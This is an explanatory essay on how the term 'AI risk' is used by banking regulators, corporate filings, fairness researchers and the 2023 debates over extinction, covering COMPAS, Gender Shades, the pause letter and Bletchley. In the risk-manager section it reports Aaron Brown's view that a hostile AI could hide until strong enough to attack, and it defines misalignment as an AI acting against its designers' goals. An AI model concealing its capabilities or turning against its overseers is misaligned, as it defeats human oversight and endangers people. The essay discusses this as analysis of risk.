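AI appears only in a footnote of the guidance. The guidance covers AI models except generative ones, which produce content such as text, and agentic ones, which carry out tasks with some independence. It leaves these out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a large bank scores loan applications with a conventional machine-learning model and has a chatbot summarise them for its staff, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the chatbot, even though a misleading summary could also lead to a wrongful refusal.

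Part of the difficulty is technical. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* points out that SR 11-7 was meant for more static models, such as a credit model with defined inputs. Validators can compare that model's predicted default rate with the actual one. This is much harder with a chatbot, which may answer the same question differently each time and whose answers often aren't predictions.

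The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that banks' use of generative and agentic AI remains subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance. The supervisors also planned to request information about how banks use AI, including these newer kinds. The request was still at the planning stage in July 2026, when the consulting firm CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*.

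A company can also insure against a risk, but ordinary policies may not cover AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is so large partly because few people used generative AI in 2021. The report also found that standard policies left significant gaps.

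### A risk manager's objection

Some risk professionals use the term in the catastrophic sense. Aaron Brown, a risk manager who writes for Bloomberg, assessed the main official documents of 2023 in a column that The Business Standard also published, as *How a professional risk manager views threats posed by AI*. He considered the NIST framework, President Biden's executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety signed by 28 countries and the European Union. He found all of them lacking. His main worry was that AI might turn on humanity.

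He objected that the documents described imagined paths to disaster and commitments to avoid them, although there are infinitely many paths and nobody can imagine most of them. There are far fewer disastrous end states. In finance, one is owing cash you cannot pay. A firm can reach that state in many ways, so a good risk manager concentrates on what would help the firm survive it.

Brown therefore recommended "reverse stress tests", which start from a disaster and work backwards. He wanted diverse groups of people to imagine themselves in 2050 as the last survivors after machines have killed almost everyone. They would then discuss what they wish people had done in 2024 to give them a way to stay alive.

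A reverse stress test partly answers Bostrom's complaint that risk management relies on trial and error, because it doesn't need any past cases. However, it assumes that some people survive the disaster. Brown himself argued that a hostile intelligence differs from an asteroid or a pandemic because it could hide until it was strong enough to attack, and then continue until its victory was total. If he is right, preparing for the aftermath may achieve little, and blocking the paths that lead there becomes more important. Tracing the paths to a failure is also necessary for everyday problems, such as finding out why a lender's model refuses good applicants.

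### What companies tell investors

US public companies must file an annual report, Form 10-K, that lists the most significant risks to the company or its securities. Leaving out an important risk can lead to lawsuits or penalties. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these filings for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot". The filings came from over 7,000 companies and covered 2020 to 2024.

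In 2020, 4% of companies mentioned AI in the risk section of their filings. By 2024 the figure was 43%, and most of the increase came after 2022. Of 385 search matches that the researchers checked by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI. In the 2024 filings, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while only 7% mentioned it in the description but not as a risk. The researchers think this may be partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates these filings, had warned companies against exaggerating their use of AI.

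The researchers then read the 2024 filings of 50 companies more closely. These were the 10 largest American technology firms, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. After removing headings and other irrelevant text, the researchers had 444 sentences to classify.

Legal risks came up most often. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment company, warned in a filing that the EU's AI Act might bring "additional compliance burdens", higher costs and significant penalties. The company counted the law as an AI risk, although the EU passed it to reduce the risks of AI.

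Competitive risks were the next most common. Companies worried that they would adopt AI too slowly, lose customers to rivals or have to make huge investments to keep up. *The dual challenge of AI* (2025), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, gives managers similar advice, separating the risks of a company's own AI projects from the risks of what others do with AI. For instance, the AI system that takes drive-through orders at the fast-food chain Wendy's might get them wrong, but Wendy's might also lose its customers to a competitor with fully robotic restaurants. The article's phrase "next existential threat to your organization" refers to a competitor.

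In the filings, companies describe the risk of falling behind competitors in building and using AI. People who use "AI risk" in the catastrophic sense often worry instead that companies will neglect safety as they race to build and use it.

Companies also mentioned harm to society, most often cyberattacks or fraud by outsiders and breaches of privacy or security. About 30% of the companies in the random and technology groups mentioned discrimination or toxic content. None of the 50 companies mentioned job losses across society, environmental damage or dangerous AI capabilities. Large technology firms tended to attribute harm to third parties who misuse their products or supply faulty data, and seldom to their own decisions. Warnings about safety could also concern a company's finances. Cognizant, a technology services company, wrote that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias could "potentially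 impact our profit margins".

Much of the language was vague enough to fit almost any company, although Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not measure how much. A company may also leave a danger out of its filing without ignoring it, because Form 10-K asks only about risks that matter to the company and its investors. The rise from 4% to 43% may reflect lawyers' caution as much as any change in what managers believe.

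### What the largest companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of documents. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025, plus 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents for these companies, including annual reports, sustainability reports, policies and statements of AI principles, and checked which of the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository each company acknowledged.

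The researchers counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. A language model first classified the relevant passages, and a human reviewer then made the final decision on each company and risk. The researchers also emailed the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents. Their emails reached 173 companies, and 16 replied.

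Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The estimated share for the largest 1,000 was 62% (95% confidence interval, 54% to 70%). The table shows the five risks that the 100 largest companies acknowledged most often, followed by five they rarely or never mentioned.

| Risk | 100 largest companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
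| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | 0% | 0.9% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0.0% |

Misalignment, a central worry in the catastrophic sense of "AI risk", means that an AI system acts against the goals or values of its designers or users. Only two of the 100 largest companies acknowledged it. Both are among the 13 that build general-purpose AI, so 15% of that group acknowledged misalignment, while 85% (11 companies) acknowledged discrimination.

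These results seem to conflict with the American filings, in which legal and competitive risks came first. The main reason is probably that the MIT repository's list of risks leaves out fines, lawsuits and falling behind a rival. A company that warned only about the cost of complying with AI laws could be among the 32% that acknowledged no risks, even though its risk officers would say they had disclosed an AI risk. The method also cannot distinguish a company that worries about the victims of discrimination from one that worries about being sued by them.

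### Do companies acknowledge the most severe risks?

To judge whether companies were discussing the most serious dangers, the researchers used their own survey from late 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey, which asked 272 experts about the same 24 risks over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers, a method called a Delphi study. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded both the survey and the disclosure study. The researchers say the bank reviewed the designs but did not influence the results.

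The experts rated how severe the harm from each risk would be between 2025 and 2030, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks scored highest, at 3.49 each, followed by power centralisation (3.47) and false information (3.44). On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and organisations took no further measures against AI risks.

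"Catastrophic" had a much lower threshold here than in debates about extinction. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would financial losses above $100 billion, even if nobody died, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies.

The disclosure study found almost no relationship between these severity ratings and what the 100 largest companies acknowledged. The rank correlation was −0.16, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical rankings). The comparison covered only 23 risks, leaving out the welfare of AI systems because the experts had found questions about it hard to interpret. With so few risks, the confidence interval ran from −0.54 to 0.28, so a weak positive relationship remains possible. The top five severity scores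 were within 0.05 points of each other, so small differences of opinion could have changed their order. Such noise makes any real correlation harder to detect.

Companies did acknowledge a risk more often when experts rated their industry as more vulnerable to it. Each extra point on the five-point vulnerability scale went with a 7.4-percentage-point rise in the chance that a company acknowledged the risk. The experts' judgments about who was most responsible for dealing with each risk made no apparent difference. Saeri and colleagues note that these findings are consistent with companies reporting what affects their own finances and neglecting harms that fall on the public. Power centralisation is an extreme case, because a company that gains power through AI has suffered no loss to record in a risk register.

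The apparent exception is the category of weapons and cyberattacks, which both the experts and the companies ranked near the top. It includes everything from better malware to biological weapons. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company in the study of American filings, warned investors that attackers with tools such as AI would make cyberattacks more frequent and larger. That warning falls in the same category as one about an engineered plague. If most companies had hackers in mind and many experts were thinking of mass deaths, their similar rankings show little agreement about the risks themselves.

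The study also omits some of the most important AI developers, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, because it covers only companies that were listed on a stock exchange in December 2025. Anthropic published its share prospectus after the sample had closed. The 85% and 15% figures therefore describe companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, and may not hold for developers founded to build advanced AI.

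Public documents also don't reliably show what a company does. A company may carefully manage a risk it never mentions, or mention one only for appearances and do nothing about it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported taking some measure against AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged any particular risk, so at least three reported measures without saying which risks they faced. Most companies that did both rarely explained which risk each measure was meant to address.

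Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a short common list of risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Each company would add the risks to which its industry is especially vulnerable, such as AI-enabled fraud for banks, and the risks for which it is responsible because of its role in developing or using AI. Reporting on this last group would be the biggest change from Form 10-K, because a company would have to discuss harm it might cause even if that harm would never cost it anything.

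## Why did fairness researchers speak of harm?

Researchers on algorithmic fairness study whether software treats some people worse than others, and who should be held responsible when it does. Companies that list discrimination as an AI risk usually mean a risk to the company. Fairness researchers start with the people subject to the decision, such as defendants, patients and loan applicants. Many of them prefer the word "harm" to "risk" because a harm has a victim, and often someone who could have prevented it. An expert can estimate and reduce a risk, which is a probability, without meeting the people it affects.

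Two early investigations became standard examples in the field. One concerned scores that American courts use, and the other concerned software that analyses faces.

### The COMPAS scores

In 2014, 18-year-old Brisha Borden and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter in Florida, then dropped them when a woman ran after them. Police arrested Borden over the items, which were worth $80. The previous summer, 41-year-old Vernon Prater had stolen tools worth $86.35. He had already served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. A program called COMPAS rated Borden, who is Black, at high risk of committing future crimes and Prater, who is white, at low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for another theft.

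*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, reported on COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe that gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions. The questions do not cover race, but one is about whether a parent ever went to jail or prison. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a plea deal in which the prosecutor recommended a year in the county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's scores and said they were about as bad as they could be. He overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison.

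To find out how often the scores were wrong, the journalists obtained them for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". The table uses the counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not arrested again, share rated higher risk | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
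| Of those arrested again, share rated low risk | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Of those rated higher risk, share arrested again | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

Northpointe rejected the analysis. The title of its formal reply, listed among the readings in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessments*, refers to demonstrating "predictive parity", which means that a given rating is about equally reliable for each group, as the last row of the table suggests.

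Both sides could be right about the numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that is arrested again, *C* the share of those people whom the score catches, and *R* the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct. The share of people wrongly rated higher risk, *F*, is then:

F = C × (1 − R)/R × p/(1 − p)

In Broward County, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose that, in both groups, a score rated 60% of the defendants who were later rearrested as higher risk, and 60% of its higher-risk ratings were correct. It would still wrongly rate as higher risk 42% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested and 26% of the white ones. The actual gap was wider, mainly because COMPAS gave higher-risk ratings to a larger share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants. The figures for *p* also count arrests, not crimes, so they partly reflect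 whom the police choose to arrest.

An official reading a score can use Northpointe's measure to judge how far to trust it, while ProPublica's measure gives the chance that a defendant who will not offend again is wrongly labeled. No calculation can settle which of these matters more.

Courts and vendors called COMPAS a "risk assessment", meaning the risk that a defendant posed to others. Even ProPublica's statisticians described people as "at risk" from the day of their score until they committed a new offence, a standard phrase for the period in which an event could happen. In this vocabulary, the 805 Black defendants with wrong ratings were a danger to the public that had not materialised. Critics needed another word to describe them as people whom the software had endangered.

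Risk scores can also keep people out of prison. In 2014, Virginia judges who used a different scoring tool sent nearly half of the nonviolent offenders it covered to alternatives. But this benefit depends on how judges use the scores, and a defendant who receives a wrong score can seldom see how the company calculated it.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so the researchers assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted them by gender and skin type.

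| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could have advertised its program as almost 94% accurate without customers learning that it failed for one in five darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poorer photographs from some countries explained the gap. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent in quality and the members' skin types varied widely, and found much the same pattern.

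"Gender Shades", a 2018 study of commercial face analysis systems, discusses bias, disparities and accountability, and uses the word "risk" only in a remark about skin cancer. It defines accountability as companies reporting results for each group and working to close the gaps. This makes a particular company responsible, whereas saying that face analysis "carries risks" does not specify who should address them.

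However, *Gender Shades* describes no victim comparable to Brisha Borden. Misjudging a politician's gender from a portrait hurts hardly anyone. The researchers worried that similar errors could do harm elsewhere, for instance if police used face recognition and accused the wrong person. Strictly speaking, they had measured a hazard and inferred that it would harm people, so one of the best-known studies of harm from AI is also a study of risk.

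### The case against "risk"

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argued in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that treating AI's harms as risks is "a choice with consequences". She wrote that people try to avoid a danger altogether but take a risk for some benefit. Regulators who treat harms as risks therefore tend to assume that people will use a technology, and ask how to fix it.

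One of Kaminski's examples is NarxCare, software that scores patients for their risk of opioid abuse. It searches prescription records for signs such as visits to several pharmacies. Some of the patients it flags are cancer patients who have to see several specialists. Doctors who ignore the warnings may fear for their licences, so a bad score can leave someone in pain without treatment. Kaminski observed that few people seriously call for an end to such monitoring, even though it might not work. Most of the discussion is about improving it.

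She had several further objections:

- Risk analysis favours harms that people can count. Regulators can set a limit for a toxic chemical much more easily than for unfairness or a loss of dignity.
- It usually looks at whole populations, so a large benefit to most people can outweigh a severe injury to a few.
- It can disguise political choices as technical ones. The dispute over COMPAS is a good illustration, since someone has to decide which errors matter most.
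- It seldom compensates anyone. A court can order payment to an injured person, but a risk assessment normally contains no such remedy.

These objections apply to the lender from the earlier examples. Its risk officer can reasonably record the new model as a success, but the model still refuses loans to 1,700 good applicants, and the register gives them no way to complain.

The word can also affect whether someone can sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), which Kaminski cites, the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone was not enough of an injury to sue for damages in federal court. A person whose problem counts only as a risk may have to wait until the harm happens.

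Kaminski thought risk regulation might fit AI well enough in many ways, and she did not want lawmakers to abandon it. Risk regulation does not always accept a technology in advance. In 1958, for example, Congress banned any food additive that research showed might cause cancer. She objected mainly to the milder version that lawmakers were choosing for AI, which relied on assessments and left little room for bans or compensation.

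### The case for acting early

The obvious reply is that engineers and lawmakers have to act before anyone gets hurt. The designer of a score used in court must choose its questions before there are any victims to consult, and no payment fully makes up for two years in prison. Kaminski, who had argued for early regulation, set out this reply at length.

Lawsuits work badly for many of the harms that concern fairness researchers. A rejected applicant may not know that a model made the decision, and proving that it did requires expensive experts and information that the company keeps secret. If many people each lose a little, suing may not be worthwhile for any of them. Rules that apply before a system is in use avoid these problems and can change its design for everyone.

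The COMPAS investigation supports this reply. Borden could see that her own score was wrong, but she could not have shown that Black defendants received such scores at nearly twice the rate of white ones. Journalists needed thousands of records and two years of arrest data to show that. Fairness researchers therefore also rely on probabilities and data about whole populations, even when they aim to help individuals.

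Risk language can also take account of the people affected. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish those who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. They hold that those who decide have ethical responsibilities to those exposed, especially when the people exposed had no say. They also distinguish harms from wrongs. A reckless driver who hits nobody has done wrong without causing harm. By the same reasoning, a county that adopts an untested score for use in court may wrong defendants even before the score produces an error.

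This answers part of Kaminski's objection, but only if people ask who bears a risk and who chose it. Many ordinary risk assessments leave those questions out.

### Harms in a list of risks

Researchers often use "risk" and "harm" to mean the same thing. Pownall and Kanayama (2025) complained about this in *Risks vs. Harms*, an opinion piece for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Pownall runs AIAAIC, which had published a list of AI harms, and both writers objected that an international report on AI safety had called it a list of hazards. They defined harms as damage that has already occurred and risks as negative impacts that will occur.

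Neither definition is quite right, because a risk may never lead to harm and people can speak of future harm. But Pownall and Kanayama made a practical argument that companies prefer "risk" because it makes real damage sound speculative, which lets them discuss safety without changing their products. They gave no evidence about companies' motives. The word is also hard to avoid, since even their own advice on holding businesses accountable for "present-day harms" includes "mitigating risks" from misinformation.

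One of the papers they criticised came from the AI company DeepMind. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, listed 21 risks from software that generates text. They sorted these into six areas:

1. Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
2. Information hazards, such as leaks of private data
3. Misinformation harms
4. Malicious uses
5. Human-computer interaction harms, such as trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human
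6. Environmental and socioeconomic harms

Three of the six areas are called "harms", although the paper calls its contents "risks". Weidinger and colleagues also divided the risks into "observed" and "anticipated" ones. Much of their evidence came from tests. In one, the language model GPT-3 completed an analogy by linking "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. Researchers had observed the behaviour, but the injury to a particular Muslim was still a prediction. "Observed risk" makes sense for such cases even if a risk lies in the future and a harm in the past, though it would be a strange way to describe what happened to Borden.

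The title of an earlier version of the work, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), correctly joins the two words, since a risk is always a risk of some harm. Other researchers used whichever word they preferred. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) cites the later version as a taxonomy of "harms", while Slattery and colleagues used it as the starting point for their AI Risk Repository, partly because it was among the most cited works they had found. As a result, the largest collection of "AI risks" included discrimination and hate speech from the start.

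The 2021 version explicitly left out superintelligence and any risk that depended on abilities several years away. Someone who learned the term "AI risk" from this paper would have read about almost none of the dangers that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind.

### How these harms came to be "near-term"

A month after *Machine Bias*, Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, drew on its findings in a New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016). She complained that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars, and called them "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Boing Boing quoted the article's closing claim that "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here".

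Four months later, Crawford also used the word "risk" for harms that had already begun. Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about the future were distracting researchers from "the real risks of deployed systems".

Crawford had written about problems "today". The label "near-term" makes sense only beside "long-term", and it spread as people compared the two groups. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute called the groups "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He traced part of their disagreement to ethics. Futurists often reason that all lives matter equally, including the far larger number that may exist in the future. Baum found it ironic that the same belief in equality leads other people to oppose racial bias.

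Baum proposed replacing the two factions with two others. "Societalists" would want AI to benefit society, whether they worried about biased courts or superintelligence. "Intellectualists" would pursue AI for its own sake. He hoped that societalists could work together to change attitudes among AI researchers, make systems of any kind more beneficial and obtain better policies. He thought they should often emphasise near-term AI, because researchers and politicians were more interested in it.

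The proposal showed a weakness in the label "presentist". Baum had applied it to both Crawford and Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Both objected to the attention superintelligence received, but Ng did so because he thought nobody could work productively on something so remote. Someone could agree with him without being interested in racial bias.

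Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also tried to bring the sides together in 2019. They wrote of "two seemingly separate communities", one concerned with "immediate or imminent challenges" and the other with "longer-term concerns and opportunities that are less certain". This wording treats how soon a problem arises and how certain it is as a single distinction.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) quote those phrases in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* and argue that the two labels combine four separate questions. The table applies these questions to the court scores and to human extinction.

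| Question | COMPAS scores | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| How advanced is the AI? | Already in use | Probably far more advanced |
| When do the effects occur? | At once, but they may last for decades | Later, and they are permanent |
| How certain are they? | Court records show the errors | Experts disagree |
| How extreme are they? | Severe for the people affected | Everyone dies |

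The most important distinction for fairness research is between an AI's capabilities and its impacts on society. Prunkl and Whittlestone treated each as a spectrum running from near to long term. A simple system can have long-lasting effects. If faulty scores lead courts to imprison more people from one neighbourhood, the prisoners' children may grow up poorer, and their answer to a question about a parent's time in prison may count against them when they are scored later. The label "near-term" hides this possibility, and Prunkl and Whittlestone warned that researchers were neglecting the long-term impacts of existing AI.

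The labels also led people to misread one another. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which most experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to help, which a survey about dates could not settle.

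## What happened when the meanings met in 2023?

Before 2023, it was mostly researchers who argued over which dangers of AI deserve attention. The argument reached governments and front pages after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Over the next eight months, an open letter, a one-sentence statement and an international summit led people who feared extinction and people who worked on present harms to answer each other in public.

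### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, issued the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

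The letter first asks whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, and whether they should automate all jobs, even the fulfilling ones. These questions are about misinformation and unemployment, which worried many people who had no interest in superintelligence. It then asks whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them, and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". These two questions concern "AI risk" in the catastrophic sense. The main text refers to "profound risks to society and humanity" but doesn't use the words "extinction" or "existential".

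A footnote to that phrase lists a book by Bostrom on superintelligence. It also lists the 2021 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, which had left superintelligence out, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the harms of ever-larger language models. The institute therefore cited research on present harms to support a letter that many readers took to be about losing control of AI.

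Many who signed the letter did not fear extinction either. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had expected a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario. They worried about misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

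The students received too few replies to say what the other signatories believed. But their interviews show that the 27,565 signatures are not a count of people who feared extinction. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent".

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

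On March 31, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to the letter, which had cited their research. They had called language models "stochastic parrots" because the programs string likely words together without understanding them. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves to help people tell synthetic media from real media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals.

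They objected mainly to describing AI as a "mind", and the social media post *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) quotes this objection at length. They argued that such language leads people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the wrong party when something goes wrong, since accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". Many fairness researchers preferred "harm" to "risk" for the same reason. The short summary introducing *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute, asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

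The four also attacked the Future of Life Institute as "longtermist", meaning that it gives great weight to people who may live far in the future. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was one of the institute's major donors. She said that some people did not have the privilege of ignoring "active harms right now".

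The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a more practical criticism. As Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) summarised it, the letter offered nothing against the harms of existing AI, such as careless misinformation, the unpaid use of artists' work and leaks of personal data. This is true of the six-month pause, which would have applied only to systems nobody had trained yet. A lender with an unfair scoring model could have kept using it. The criticism is less fair to the letter as a whole, which also called for auditing, watermarking and liability for harm caused by AI.

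### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30. The center asked people to agree that the world should treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of the three company heads is among the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute listed for its letter.

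The title contains "AI risk", but the sentence below it mentions only extinction. Anyone who learned the term from this page would reasonably conclude that it meant the risk of extinction from AI. Lee Sharkey had objected to a similar narrowing in 2017, but now some of the most powerful people in the industry had signed a statement that narrowed the term this way.

The center used the term more broadly elsewhere. A short introduction above the statement refers to "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and explains that the sentence is meant to help people voice concern about some of the most severe. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment", and the release called it crucial to address harms that people were already suffering.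 But the sentence that people signed included none of these qualifications. The release's headline also made a claim about the size of the risk, putting it "on Scale with Nuclear War", while the signatories had agreed only that it should be a priority alongside nuclear war.

A signature on this statement was easier to interpret than one on the pause letter, because the statement made only one claim. It also committed the signatory to very little. The pause proposed in the letter would have stopped OpenAI from training its next model, whereas the statement didn't specify what anyone should do, how soon or at whose expense.

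Critics saw this as convenient. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collected some of their reactions. Ryan Calo, who had criticised such fears with Kate Crawford in 2016, replied that if AI threatened humanity, it would be by worsening inequality, degrading information and exploiting natural resources. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and suspected that its real target was the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed soon after suggesting that European rules might force his company to leave Europe.

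In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

### The Bletchley summit

On November 1 and 2, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* focused the agenda mainly on two risks from "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. These were misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government wrote that this focus was "not to minimise the wider societal risks", and pointed to work on other harms at bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

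Some critics objected to the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had called "frontier model" "an undefinable moving-target term". He thought it excluded existing models from regulation. The frontier moves whenever a company releases something better, so a model can leave the category without becoming safer. The category would also never have included a lender's scoring model.

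Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American and British trade union federations. Cantwell-Corn (2023) published much of the text in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* on behalf of Connected by Data, one of three groups that coordinated the letter. The signatories wrote that the risks and harms of AI were "felt in the here and now". Their examples were losing a job because of an algorithm and being "unfairly profiled for a loan based on your identity or postcode".

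The signatories thought the summit was "overly focused on speculation". They also objected to the guest list, because they thought the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while giving a few companies a chance to shape the rules. The government could have dealt with either complaint alone, since a summit on discrimination could have had the same guest list. They argued in the letter that dealing with present dangers would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

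Other people argued that the word "existential" should also cover present harms. The American vice president, Kamala Harris, spoke at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day. According to Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023), she said that people often used "existential threats" for AI-made bioweapons and huge cyberattacks, because these could endanger humanity's existence, but she wanted action on the full range of dangers. Amba Kak, who leads the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, spoke inside the summit the next day. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (2023), she recalled Harris saying that the risks were also existential when an elderly person lost health coverage or facial recognition led to a false imprisonment.

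A false imprisonment may well be existential for the prisoner, but in Bostrom's scheme it would be a personal risk, at the opposite end of the scale from an existential one. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) extended "existential" in another direction. Its notes of one discussion described the societal risks of existing frontier AI as an "existential threat to democracy". LessWrong users had worried about this kind of widening.

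*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, first lists human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the issues that need attention, and calls all of them "critically important". It then says that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but doesn't use the words "existential" or "extinction".

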